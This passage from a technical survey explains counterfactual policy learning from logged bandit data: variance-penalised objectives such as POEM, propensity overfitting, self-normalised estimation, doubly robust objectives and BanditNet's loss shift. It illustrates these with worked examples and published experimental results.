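After the worst-case shift, a policy that avoids every recorded action still has an objective of 0 for any λ, but 0 is now the worst possible estimate. Other policies have negative estimates, to which the objective adds a variance penalty weighted by λ. If λ is large enough to make the objective of every other policy positive, the policy that avoids the data has the lowest objective again.

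The first advertising log, with 40 clicks on advert A and 20 on advert B, shows how easily this can happen. Count a click as −1 and a non-click as 0. Add a third advert, C, which the logging policy never showed. Without a cap, the objectives are:

| λ | Always B | Logging policy | Always C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100 | −0.060 | 0 | Always B |
| 1 | −0.078 | −0.052 | 0 | Always B |
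| 5 | 0.011 | −0.022 | 0 | Logging policy |
| 15 | 0.232 | 0.053 | 0 | Always C |

The logging policy's objective becomes positive when λ passes 8. No mixture of A and B keeps a negative objective beyond that value, so a learner would then choose C, about which the log contains no information. The theorem's value of λ is 14.8, well above 8. The theorem still holds, and its bound for always choosing C is valid. But with so few clicks, the bounds for all the policies are vacuous, so a policy's having the lowest bound is no reason to choose it.

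Swaminathan and Joachims recommend choosing M and λ by cross-validation. If M is too small, every weight gets clipped and every policy receives the same estimate, M times the average recorded loss. They suggest starting with M near the largest recorded propensity divided by the smallest, and with a λ that keeps the logging policy's objective below 0. In the advertising log, these rules give M = 4 and λ below 8. An M of 4 would still clip the weight of 5 that each record of B gets under the policy that always shows B.

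Another remedy is to change the weights. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) still combines a clipped estimate with a variance penalty, but subtracts 1 from each clipped weight. The logging policy's contributions are then all 0. An avoiding policy has a weight of −1 on every record, so its estimate is positive when losses are zero or below. Its contributions also vary as much as the recorded losses, so its variance is no longer zero.

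London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, replace the variance penalty with a penalty on the squared distance between the new policy's parameters and the logging policy's. This penalty grows as the new policy moves away from the logging policy, so a policy can't escape it by avoiding the logged data.

### POEM

Swaminathan and Joachims turned the objective into an algorithm, the Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models (POEM). Its policies score each action with a weighted sum of features and choose an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The algorithm adjusts the feature weights by gradient descent.

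The variance term complicates this because it depends on all the records together, whereas fast training methods update the weights from a few records at a time. At the start of each pass through the log, POEM therefore replaces the standard deviation with an upper bound that is a sum over records:

√Var ≤ A · Σ uᵢ + B · Σ uᵢ² + C

The algorithm computes A, B and C from the current policy, for which the two sides are equal. It then trains on small batches and recomputes the constants for the next pass. On the dataset with the most labels of the four in the main experiments, each run took 276 seconds, compared with 950 for ordinary gradient descent on the full objective and 49 for batch-by-batch training without the penalty.

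*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) objects that the penalty requires a pass over the entire dataset, which scales poorly. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds that the objective isn't convex, which makes it hard to analyse, and that the penalty isn't linked to whether an improvement is statistically significant.

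### Experiments on simulated logs

Swaminathan and Joachims tested POEM on four public datasets in which each example can have several labels. They trained a logging policy on 5% of the labelled examples, then had it guess a set of labels for every training example, in four passes through the data. The log recorded each guess, its propensity and the number of wrong labels (the *Hamming loss*), but not which labels were wrong. They set aside a quarter of each log for tuning and repeated the procedure ten times.

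They set M to the ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile of the propensities, and reported that any reasonably large cap, such as 100, worked just as well. They tried values of λ from one millionth of the calibrated value up to the calibrated value itself. The table gives the average Hamming loss on test examples. "Batch" means training on the full log at each step, and "stochastic" means training on 100 records at a time.

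| | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 6 | 14 | 22 | 4 |
| Labelled training examples | 1,211 | 1,500 | 21,519 | 23,149 |
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| Plain IPS, batch | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| POEM, batch | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| Plain IPS, stochastic | 1.519 | 4.614 | 3.023 | 1.118 |
| POEM, stochastic | 1.143 | 4.517 | 2.522 | 0.996 |
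| Fully supervised model | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

POEM beat plain IPS in all eight comparisons. Each difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, but the sizes varied widely. On LYRL with batch training, plain IPS achieved a loss 0.542 lower than the logging policy's, and the variance penalty reduced it by another 0.003. On TMC, the penalty nearly doubled the improvement, from 0.637 to 1.248. The supervised model, which was trained on the correct labels, did far better than both methods in every case.

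These experiments test the variance penalty but not the shift, because no method trained on the original losses. Plain IPS here is POEM with λ set to 0, so it too trained on shifted losses. The logging policies gave every set of labels a positive probability, so actions were missing from the logs only by chance.

The theorem also gives no useful guarantee for the resulting policies. On Scene, POEM had 294 features for each of 6 labels, so it had to fit 1,764 weights on about 3,600 records. Standard estimates of log N grow at least in proportion to the number of weights. Even if log N were only equal to the number of weights and the cap were 1, the theorem's last term would exceed 7. The theorem motivates the form of the penalty, but the evidence that the penalty works is the loss on the test examples.

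Swaminathan and Joachims also varied the randomness of the logging policy on LYRL. POEM's improvement was generally larger when the logging policy was more random. When the logging policy was almost deterministic, POEM did no better than always taking that policy's most probable choice.

Faury and colleagues reran the main comparison with the original code and 20 repetitions. POEM again had a lower average loss than clipped IPS on all four datasets, though the gap was much larger on TMC (2.191 against 2.776) than on Scene (1.157 against 1.163). Their own method, which limits the adversary by a different divergence, beat POEM on three of the four datasets.

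London and Sandler found a case where POEM, despite its variance penalty, did worse than the logging policy. They built logs from two image collections, with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. On Fashion-MNIST, which has 10 classes, POEM chose the correct label 81% of the time, compared with 51% for the logging policy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, POEM was correct 33% of the time and the logging policy 38%. Policies learned with two versions of London and Sandler's penalty on distance from the logging policy were correct 56% and 61% of the time. Part of that advantage comes from the logging policy, which had learned from 1,000 fully labelled images.

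### Tests on real logs

The journal article adds a pilot study at Bloomberg. An existing system picked the best answer to a user's query from a pool of candidates, or gave no answer. To create a usable log, the system chose at random, favouring candidates with high scores, and users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. From about 4,000 training records, POEM found a policy that improved this feedback by an estimated 30% or more over the existing system. Without the variance penalty, the learned policy was an estimated 3.5% worse than the existing system. Both figures are inverse-propensity estimates from a small test set of logged records, and Swaminathan and Joachims did not report a live trial, so the result is suggestive at best.

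Results on the much larger Criteo advertising log are mixed. Lefortier and colleagues estimated 58.0 ± 3.4 clicks per 10,000 banners for POEM, compared with 54.1 for plain IPS and 53.5 for the logging policy. When *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (2019) reran the published scripts, POEM's estimate was 52.7 ± 1.6 and the logging policy's was 53.4. None of the methods in the rerun beat the logging policy. The same paper reports that the rankings differed between parts of the data and that the error margins were much too narrow, probably because a few records had enormous weights and the evaluation did not clip them.

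## Policies that avoid the log and policies that copy it

Even when the logging policy has full support, a flexible policy can lower its estimated risk without improving its decisions, either by avoiding the few actions in a finite log or by copying them.

Suppose a logging policy chooses uniformly among 100 actions, and its log has 50 records, each from a different context. The logging policy has full support and the weights are not capped, so the inverse-propensity estimate is unbiased for every policy. Suppose also that an engineer fixed a *deterministic* policy, which always picks the same action in a given context, before seeing the log. This policy has a 1% chance of matching any one record, so it matches none of the 50 with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. When it matches none, all its weights are zero and its estimate is 0 whatever the losses are.

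Each matching record has a weight of 100, so it adds 100/50 = 2 times its loss to the estimate. In the table, every action the policy chooses has a loss of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the policy's true risk is 0.5.

| Matching records | Chance | Estimate, losses from 0 to 1 | Estimate, shifted losses (1 added back) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 0 | 1 |
| One | 30.6% | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 7.6% | 2 | −1 |
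| Three or more | 1.4% | 3 or more | −2 or less |

Both columns of estimates average 0.5. The most common result makes the policy look perfect with nonnegative losses but gives it the worst possible risk with shifted losses, so the most common error with shifted losses is conservative. However, the other 39.5% of logs then make the policy look better than it is, and about one log in eleven gives an estimate of −1 or lower, a risk that no policy can have.

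A policy fixed in advance rarely gets a very low estimate, but a learner searches for policies that do. If it can choose any deterministic policy, 61% of them avoid all 50 records and have an estimated risk of 0 under nonnegative losses. Only one choice of actions for the 50 contexts copies every record. It has a weight of 100 on each record, so under shifted losses its estimated risk is −49 if every recorded loss is 0.5.

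The lowest estimate is too low on average whichever sign the losses have. On any log, the lowest estimate is at most the estimate of some other policy π′. Averaging over logs gives

E[ min IPS(π) ] ≤ E[ IPS(π′) ] = R(π′)

This holds for every π′, including the best one, so the expected lowest estimate is at most the lowest true risk. A shift can change the size of the difference and which policies cause it, but it can't make the lowest estimate too high on average.

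### Matching integers

In *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, Swaminathan and Joachims give an example in which shifting the loss makes the learned policy avoid the logged actions instead of copying them. The contexts and actions are both the integers from 1 to k. An action equal to its context has a loss of −2, and every other action has a loss of −1. The logging policy picks actions uniformly at random. The best policy always picks the action equal to the context, so its risk is −2.

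Now consider a policy that takes the recorded action in every recorded context. If the contexts in the log all differ, each record has a weight of k. No recorded loss is above −1, so

IPS(copying policy) = (1/n) Σᵢ k δᵢ ≤ −k

With k = 100, the estimate is −100 or lower, although no action has a loss below −2. The policy's true average loss in the recorded contexts is close to −1, because a random action matches its context with probability only 1/k. Repeated contexts weaken the effect. If only l of the n contexts are distinct, a policy that copies one recorded action for each distinct context has an estimate of −kl/n or lower. With k = 100 and 50 records, typically about 39 or 40 contexts are distinct, so the estimate is around −79 or lower.

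The best policy is fixed and deterministic, so with k = 100 and 50 records it matches no record in 61% of logs. Its estimate is 0 when there are no matches, and each match lowers the estimate by 4. The paper puts this estimate close to −2. When a reviewer questioned the claim, Swaminathan and Joachims changed it to "around -2 or larger". The revised claim is still not quite right, since a single match gives −4. However, the copying policy's estimate is so much lower that the learner will almost always choose that policy.

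Adding 2 to every loss gives correct actions a loss of 0 and all others a loss of 1, so copying wrong actions now raises the estimate. The best policy has an estimate and a risk of 0, but the learner can't distinguish it from any policy that picks an unrecorded action in every recorded context. Such a policy also has an estimate of 0, although its true average loss in those contexts is close to 1.

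The worst-case shift falls between these two cases. It subtracts the maximum loss, −1, which gives correct actions a loss of −1 and wrong actions a loss of 0. Records of wrong actions then contribute nothing, so copying them brings no advantage over the best policy. This works because the example has only two loss values. If a third kind of action had a loss of −1.5, the shift would change it to −0.5, and the learner would copy that action wherever it appeared in the log, even though a better one was available.

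### Propensity overfitting

Swaminathan and Joachims use the name *propensity overfitting* for lowering the estimated risk by changing the mean weight S. They contrast it with *loss overfitting*, the familiar kind, in which a learner fits chance patterns in the losses. A constant C added to every loss has a simple effect on the estimate:

IPS with losses δ + C = IPS with losses δ + C · S(π)

If C is large and positive, the easiest way to reduce the estimate is to reduce S by avoiding the logged actions. If C is large and negative, the easiest way is to increase S by copying them. A policy fixed in advance has an expected S of 1, but in the log with 100 actions and 50 distinct contexts, a learner that can pick any policy can set S anywhere between 0 and 100.

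POEM's variance penalty limits propensity overfitting in many cases, but it can be zero for a copying policy, just as it can for an avoiding policy. In the integer example with the original losses, suppose the contexts all differ and no recorded action is correct. Under the copying policy, every record then contributes −k, or −M if there is a cap M below k. The contributions are all equal, so the sample variance is zero.

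The more flexible a learner's policies are, the more completely it can avoid or copy the log. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) studies policies that can fit every record separately, as large neural networks often can. The paper uses rewards rather than losses, so each record contributes its reward times π(aᵢ | xᵢ)/pᵢ. The learner maximizes this contribution by giving the recorded action a probability of 1 if the reward is positive and 0 if it is negative, regardless of the size of the reward or the propensity.

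If two actions have rewards of 0.9 and 0.4, the learner chooses whichever one the log contains. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call an objective *action-stable* if a single policy remains optimal whichever action the logging policy drew. An importance-weighted objective is action-stable only if exactly one action in each context has a positive reward after the shift. The learner finds the right policy only if that action is the best one. Finding a shift that achieves this in every context is, in general, as hard as predicting the reward of every action.

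For problems with two actions, there is also a proven lower bound on the damage. In the logged contexts, the expected shortfall from the best policy is at least τ times the average gap between the two rewards, counting only contexts where the objective is unstable. Every propensity is at least τ, which is highest, at 1/2, when the logging policy is uniform. Uniform logging keeps the largest weights small, which helps when estimating a fixed policy, but it also gives the largest guaranteed shortfall. In some problems, the shortfall of a policy that copies the action from the nearest recorded context never shrinks as data is added, even when the rewards have no noise.

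Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, with a reward for guessing the right class. They trained one network with rewards of 1.1 for a right guess and 0.1 for a wrong one, and another with rewards of 0.9 and −0.1. The rewards differed only by a constant shift of 0.2, but the first network had a much larger error from seeing only the logged guesses. A network trained to predict rewards, used to pick the action with the highest prediction, did best overall, though the second network did about as well on one of the two logs. They point out that most earlier tests used classification data with rewards of 1 and 0, for which a suitable constant shift is easy to find. Graded rewards usually have no such constant.

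### The same logs with positive and negative losses

Swaminathan and Joachims measured both kinds of propensity overfitting on the four datasets from their POEM experiments, and generated the logs in the same way. They trained POEM and Norm-POEM, a version that divides the risk estimate by the mean weight, each once with the losses translated to be positive and once with them translated to be negative. The table gives averages over ten runs. The test loss is the average number of wrong labels.

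| | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean weight** | | | | |
| POEM, positive losses | 0.274 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.175 |
| POEM, negative losses | 1.782 | 5.352 | 2.802 | 1.230 |
| Norm-POEM, positive losses | 0.981 | 0.840 | 0.941 | 0.945 |
| Norm-POEM, negative losses | 0.981 | 0.821 | 0.938 | 0.945 |
| **Test loss** | | | | |
| Logging policy | 1.511 | 5.577 | 3.442 | 1.459 |
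| POEM, positive losses | 2.059 | 5.441 | 17.305 | 2.399 |
| POEM, negative losses | 1.200 | 4.520 | 2.152 | 0.914 |
| Norm-POEM, positive losses | 1.058 | 3.881 | 2.079 | 0.799 |
| Norm-POEM, negative losses | 1.045 | 3.876 | 2.072 | 0.799 |

With positive losses, POEM avoided the log on every dataset and did worse than the logging policy on three of the four. On TMC, it got 17.3 of the 22 labels wrong, while tossing a coin for each label would get 11 wrong. The logging policy's guesses were mostly right, so avoiding them led POEM to wrong labels. A policy that reversed every label in those guesses would get 18.6 wrong, only slightly more than POEM. POEM also did worse than coin tosses on LYRL, which has four labels. The exception was Yeast, where POEM almost completely avoided the log, with a mean weight of 0.028, but still did slightly better than the logging policy.

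With negative losses, POEM put too much weight on the log, especially on Yeast, but it beat the logging policy on all four datasets. This result is direct evidence for the shift, which the earlier POEM experiments did not test. Copying was much less harmful than avoidance. A policy that copied one random record per context would do about as well as the logging policy in those contexts. POEM could do better because each training example appeared in the log four times, so it could favour the guess with the lowest loss. Copying is much less useful when the logging policy is poor. In the integer example, it gives a loss close to −1 when −2 is possible.

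### Dividing by the mean weight

Norm-POEM uses the self-normalised estimate, SNIPS:

SNIPS(π) = Σᵢ δᵢ wᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ = IPS(π) / S(π)

SNIPS is a weighted average of the recorded losses, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. In the integer example, if no recorded action is correct, the copying policy has an estimate of −1 instead of −100. The best policy has an estimate of −2 whenever it matches at least one record.

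Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to every policy's SNIPS estimate, so a shift cannot change which policy has the lowest estimate. In the advertising log with 780 appearances of advert A and 220 of advert B, the shift determined whether always showing A or always showing B had the lower IPS estimate. The SNIPS estimates are 0.95 for always showing A and 0.90 for always showing B, which are the true risks, and B's estimate stays lower under any shift.

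Self-normalisation also often reduces noise. For the policy that shows A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, with a log of 1,000 records, IPS has a standard error of about 0.046 when losses are 0 and 1, and about 0.018 when they are −1 and 0. SNIPS has a standard error of about 0.017 in both cases.

However, SNIPS is biased. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is just the recorded loss, whatever the target policy. Its expected value is then the logging policy's risk (0.94 in this example) rather than the target policy's (0.91). Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that the bias is of order 1/n, where n is the number of records. For this policy it is about 0.03/n, or 0.00003 with 1,000 records, which is tiny compared with the standard error. Swaminathan and Joachims prove that, under full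 support, SNIPS converges to the true risk of any fixed policy, since the numerator divided by n converges to R(π) and the mean weight converges to 1. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* derives a high-confidence lower bound on a policy's value from SNIPS, using a separate inequality to control the bias.

If no record matches the target policy, SNIPS is 0/0 and needs a default value. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) uses 1/2, the midpoint of the range. In its test problem the true value is either 1/4 or 3/4, so this default is wrong by 1/4 in both cases. In the example with 100 actions and 50 records, 61% of logs would have no matching record.

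The mean weight can also serve as a check, since a value far from 1 suggests that the risk estimate is unreliable. However, *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) notes that there is no precise guideline for when to reject an estimate on this basis. Whether a value is too far from 1 depends on how much the weights vary. In the advertising log, a mean weight of 1.075 is only 1.6 standard errors above 1. In the example with 100 actions, the standard error of the mean weight for a deterministic policy is 1.4. A mean weight of 0 is therefore only 0.7 standard errors below 1, while the copying policy's mean weight of 100 is 70 standard errors above it. In a small log, the check can thus catch a policy that copies every record but not one that avoids every record.

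In the experiments, Norm-POEM's mean weights stayed between 0.82 and 0.98, and its test losses were almost the same whether the losses were positive or negative. The small differences probably come from the numerical optimisation, since the objective isn't convex. Norm-POEM had a lower average test loss than POEM on all four datasets, and each difference was significant at the 5% level.

When a reviewer asked how much the results varied between runs, Swaminathan and Joachims replied with the ten results for Yeast. Norm-POEM had the lower loss in nine of them, although the reply says all ten. Its loss was lower by more than 1.0 in the five runs with the best logging policies. In the other five, it ranged from 0.31 lower to 0.15 higher. Almost all of the average improvement of 0.64 on Yeast therefore comes from half the runs.

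Norm-POEM also trained faster than POEM when both used the same optimiser, taking 228 seconds on TMC compared with POEM's 717. Swaminathan and Joachims found that POEM's parameters grew large as it pushed the probability of every training record with a negative loss towards 1. The mean weights also show this copying behaviour.

Self-normalised training still needed the variance penalty on TMC, where removing the penalty raised the test loss from 2.072 to 3.609, worse than the logging policy's 3.442. On the other three datasets, removing it raised the test loss by less than 0.03.

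### Keeping one good record

A weighted average has a different weakness, because a learner can improve it by dropping the low-reward records. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, prove this for rewards between 0 and 1. They first show that when all the recorded rewards are positive, giving every recorded output a probability of 1 maximises the inverse-propensity estimate, which is the copying problem again. Self-normalisation removes this problem, because raising the probability of a low-reward output lowers the average.

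However, SNIPS reaches its maximum whenever the policy gives some probability to at least one record with the highest reward and none to any record with a lower reward. The following example has three sentences, each with one recorded translation. The translations have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, and all the propensities are 1.

| Probability given to the three recorded translations | IPS | SNIPS |
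|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.633 | 0.950 |
| 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.003 | 1.000 |

The last policy never produces the translation with a reward of 0.9 and almost never produces the best one, but SNIPS gives it a perfect score. The policy moves probability away from the recorded translations, and the log gives no information about where that probability should go. Lawrence and colleagues point out that it could go to worse translations and make the new system worse than the old one. They suggest that stopping training early, based on a validation set, can keep the learner from reaching this extreme, but early stopping doesn't control where the probability goes.

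Norm-POEM's variance penalty does not rule out this solution either. The penalty is the square root of

Σᵢ (δᵢ − SNIPS)² wᵢ² / (Σᵢ wᵢ)²

If only the records with the lowest loss have positive weight, their losses all equal the estimate and every term is zero. In the experiments on the four datasets, the mean weights show that Norm-POEM did not come close to this extreme, perhaps because its policies were simple linear rules. In a large log, the mean weight would usually reveal the problem. It is 0.003 for the last policy in the translation example.

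When support is missing, this failure can occur even with unlimited data. In the earlier example with actions a, b and c, the logging policy never chose c. A policy that chooses a 1% of the time and c 99% of the time has a risk of 0.893. On a long log, SNIPS estimates its risk as 0.2, the same as for always choosing a, because only the records of a have nonzero weight.

Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in short-video recommendation in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*. The actions are continuous settings that determine how much each objective, such as likes or shares, counts in the ranking. If the log contains only settings from a limited range, a learner can shrink the denominator of SNIPS by moving towards or beyond the edge of that range. Jeunen and colleagues argue that this raises the estimated reward, but the numerator shrinks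 too, so the estimate rises only if the records that lose the most weight have below-average rewards.

### A predicted reward for every action

Lawrence and colleagues recommend a *doubly robust* objective, which adds a model that predicts the reward of any action, recorded or not. In the form they use, the objective is

(1/n) Σᵢ [ (rᵢ − c r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) wᵢ/S + c Σₐ r̂(xᵢ, a) π(a | xᵢ) ]

Here rᵢ is the recorded reward, r̂ is the predicted reward, and c is either 1 or a value chosen to reduce the variance. The second part covers all possible actions, so moving probability to an action with a low predicted reward lowers the objective. The first part uses the log to correct errors in the predictions.

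*Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) provides the evidence. It adapted a German-to-English translation system to TED talks and a French-to-English system to news articles. Commercial systems usually show only their most probable translation, so the main logs contain no randomness and the propensities are all set to 1. The logs had about 122,000 sentences for TED and 30,000 for news. The simulated feedback was a BLEU score for each sentence, which measures how closely a translation matches a human reference. The table gives the original system's BLEU score on the test set and the improvement from each method. The last column gives the improvement from training on the human references.

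| | Original system | SNIPS | Doubly robust, c = 1 | Doubly robust, tuned c | Trained on references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED, no randomness | 22.76 | +0.67 | +1.41 | +2.02 | +2.82 |
| News, no randomness | 25.27 | +0.94 | +1.05 | +1.13 | +2.81 |
| TED, random logging | 22.76 | +0.58 | +2.04 | +2.09 | +2.82 |

SNIPS improved the original system in all three cases, so it did not collapse into the worst solutions that the theorem allows. The doubly robust objectives did better, by a wide margin on TED and a narrow one on news. The results don't show how much self-normalisation helped, because the comparison leaves out the unnormalised objective.

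The reward model did not need to be accurate for individual sentences. On TED, its predictions for single sentences were off by 15 BLEU points on average, although its overall average was off by less than 1. The doubly robust objective was better for learning, but it estimated a policy's quality less accurately than SNIPS. In a separate test on 10,000 randomly logged TED sentences, SNIPS was off by 4.0 BLEU points on average, while the doubly robust estimates were off by 8.0 with c = 1 and 6.1 with the tuned c. Giving some score to translations outside the log seems to have mattered more for learning than accuracy did.

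The remedy also has limits when the reward model is very flexible. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that if the model fits every recorded reward exactly and c = 1, the first part of the objective has no errors to correct. The method then just chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, unless the predictions for each record come from a model trained on other records.

### Reweighting the contexts

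Propensity overfitting can go unnoticed even when the mean weight is exactly 1. Suppose a hospital chose between two treatments at random for 100 patients. Of the 50 with mild illness, 5 died, and of the 50 with severe illness, 30 died. The treatments make no difference, so every policy has a risk of 0.35. A policy that copies the recorded treatment for every mildly ill patient and picks the other treatment for every severely ill one has weights of 2 for the first group and 0 for the second.

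The mean weight is 1, and both IPS and SNIPS estimate the risk as 0.10. Shifting the losses and then undoing the shift does not change either estimate. The policy looks good only because the estimates leave out the severely ill patients, but a treatment policy cannot choose which patients arrive at the hospital.

Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, identify this problem by splitting SNIPS into three parts. With the sign of the middle term corrected, their decomposition is

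SNIPS = Σₓ p̂(x) v(x) + Σₓ (W(x) − p̂(x)) v(x) + error within contexts

Here v(x) is the policy's true expected reward in context x, p̂(x) is that context's share of the records, and W(x) is its share of the total weight. The first part is the average the estimate should give. The second part is positive when the policy gives extra weight to contexts with high rewards and little weight to contexts with low ones.

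Liu and colleagues explain why several common precautions are not enough. Shifting the rewards has no effect on SNIPS. A separate validation log may have the same gap. For instance, if the policy gives severely ill patients treatments that doctors rarely chose for them, few records in either log will match the policy. Restricting the policy to actions with a reasonable probability under the logging policy does not help if the log is too small to contain all those actions in every kind of context. The problem is worse for treatments with many steps, because the weight of a patient's record is a product over all the steps, so a single mismatch with a deterministic policy makes the weight zero.

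Their method, POELA, allows an action only if the log contains it in the same context or a similar one. As the log grows, this eventually allows every action that the logging policy might choose. They tested it on a simulator of brain tumours treated with chemotherapy over 30 months, with 1,000 simulated patients for training and 1,000 for validation. A score of 0 corresponds to random treatment and 100 to the best policy found by direct trial in the simulator. POELA averaged 95.9 over five runs, and a version of Norm-POEM with a neural network scored 77.3. The validation estimates were 1.3 points too low for POELA and 15.7 points too high for Norm-POEM. In a second version of the simulator, where the observations contained everything needed to predict the next step, POELA scored 89.5 and a cautious method that learned to predict future rewards scored almost 100.

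Liu and colleagues also used hospital records of 14,971 patients with sepsis, scoring each patient 100 for surviving 90 days and 0 for dying. On the test records, the clinicians' average score was 81.1, so about 19% of the patients died. The estimated scores were 92.3 for POELA's policy and 86.9 for the Norm-POEM version. These are self-normalised estimates too, so the simulator results are stronger evidence that POELA's policies are better.

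The Norm-POEM version's policy gave patients who died only 0.3% of the total weight on the training records. A better policy should give less weight to treatments that ended in death, but some patients would die under any treatment, so a share this small suggests that the policy was avoiding their records. With POELA the share was 2.8%, about nine times as large but still far below the proportion of patients who died.

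## Choosing the shift from data: BanditNet and variance-minimising baselines

The worst-case shift sets the constant without using the logged data, and self-normalisation makes the constant irrelevant. A learner can also choose the constant from the logged data. Joachims and colleagues did this in 2018 because they wanted to train a deep neural network on the self-normalised objective and could not do so directly.

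Large networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters using a few records at a time. This requires a gradient for each record that is correct on average over the log. SNIPS is a ratio of two sums, so each record's contribution to its gradient depends on all the other records and can't be computed from one record at a time. BanditNet, the method of Joachims and colleagues, replaces the ratio with a series of ordinary inverse-propensity problems.

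### From a ratio to a shifted loss

Suppose someone knew S\*, the mean weight of the policy with the lowest SNIPS estimate. Among policies with that mean weight the denominator of SNIPS is constant, so the policy with the lowest SNIPS estimate is also the one with the lowest IPS estimate. The task becomes

minimise IPS(π) subject to S(π) = S\*

A Lagrange multiplier λ moves the constraint into the objective:

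L(π, λ) = IPS(π) − λ (S(π) − S\*) = (1/n) Σᵢ (δᵢ − λ) wᵢ + λS\*

The last term is the same for every policy, so for a given λ the learner minimises plain IPS with λ subtracted from every loss. Stochastic gradient descent can minimise this objective.

Nobody knows S\* in advance, so Joachims and colleagues search over λ instead. They train one policy for each of several values of λ, then compute each policy's mean weight and its SNIPS estimate on the training log. They keep the policy with the lowest estimate.

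The search is orderly because the mean weight rises with λ. Let πₐ and π_b minimise the shifted objective for λₐ and λ_b, with λₐ < λ_b, and suppose that the two policies do not tie. Each is then better under its own shift:

IPS(πₐ) − λₐ S(πₐ) < IPS(π_b) − λₐ S(π_b)

IPS(π_b) − λ_b S(π_b) < IPS(πₐ) − λ_b S(πₐ)

Adding the two lines cancels the IPS terms and leaves (λ_b − λₐ) S(πₐ) < (λ_b − λₐ) S(π_b), so S(πₐ) < S(π_b).

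Joachims and colleagues also bound the range of mean weights worth searching. If every propensity is at least p, the truly best policy has a mean weight between 1 − ε and 1 + ε with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−2nε²p²). For example, with 50,000 records and a smallest propensity of 0.054, the best policy's mean weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 with a probability of at least about 90%.

Choosing λ by the SNIPS estimate alone can still lead to a policy that keeps only one good record. In the earlier example of three translations, the losses (1 minus the reward) are 0, 0.1 and 0.8. A flexible policy copies every record whose loss is below λ and avoids the rest.

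| λ | Records copied | Mean weight | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | First | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | First and second | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 1 | All three | 1 | 0.30 |

The smallest λ gives the lowest SNIPS estimate in the example. More generally, with exact minimisation, lowering λ towards v, the lowest SNIPS estimate that any policy can reach, never raises the learned policy's SNIPS estimate. At λ = v, the shifted objective is zero both for the policy with the lowest SNIPS estimate and for a policy that avoids every record, so minimising it does not favour the first over the second.

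### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Joachims and colleagues tested BanditNet on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer residual network, a standard image classifier of the time. They wrote a logging policy by hand that guessed the wrong class for about 49% of the training images. The log recorded each guess, its propensity and its loss, which was 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. They trained for 1,000 passes through the data, well past convergence, so that stopping early could not hide any overfitting. They left out the variance penalty because the dataset has no validation set for tuning it.

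The learned policy's error on test images fell from 13% to 8.2% as the log grew from 50,000 to 250,000 guesses. With the largest logs, it matched the same network trained in the ordinary way on all 50,000 correct labels. This is not very surprising, because a right guess reveals the label and the largest log had about five guesses per image. If the guesses for an image were independent, at least one would be right for 97% of the images.

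The choice of λ mattered a good deal. With 50,000 records, Joachims and colleagues tried nine values from 0.65 to 1.05. Test error was low for values between 0.8 and 1.0 and rose on both sides. SNIPS estimates on the training log roughly followed the same pattern, which supports using them to choose λ, at least within that grid. The mean weight rose from below 1 to above 1 over the grid, as the proof predicts. Its standard error was below 0.013 for every policy, so Joachims and colleagues advise discarding any policy whose mean weight is outside the range 0.974 to 1.026.

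With no shift (λ = 0), the network did worse than the logging policy. The upper end of the good range, λ = 1, is the worst-case shift, because the largest possible loss is 1. Following the 2015 advice would therefore have given a good value without any search.

REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for policies that generate their own training data, commonly subtracts a *baseline* equal to the expected loss of the current policy. That baseline would have failed here, because the expected loss of the best policies in this experiment was between 0.083 and 0.130, far below the good range.

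The difference between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9 must come from how the network is optimised or how it generalises, because exact minimisation would not produce this failure. For any λ strictly between 0 and 1, only right guesses have negative shifted losses, so a network that can fit every record would copy all the right guesses and avoid all the wrong ones. That policy has a SNIPS estimate of 0 and, unlike the policy in the translation example, keeps every good record.

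### Noise in the gradient

The shift could be chosen to reduce the noise in each training step. *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues, 2024) shows that three methods with different motivations take the same step: subtracting a baseline β, BanditNet's subtraction of λ, and a doubly robust objective whose reward model predicts one constant for every action. Each method divides the gradient of the recorded action's probability by that action's propensity and multiplies the result by δ − β.

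Under full support the choice of β does not change the average step. The probabilities of all actions sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and the baseline's contribution averages out. It does change the variance, which is smallest at

β = E₀[ ‖∇π‖² δ / π₀² ] / E₀[ ‖∇π‖² / π₀² ]

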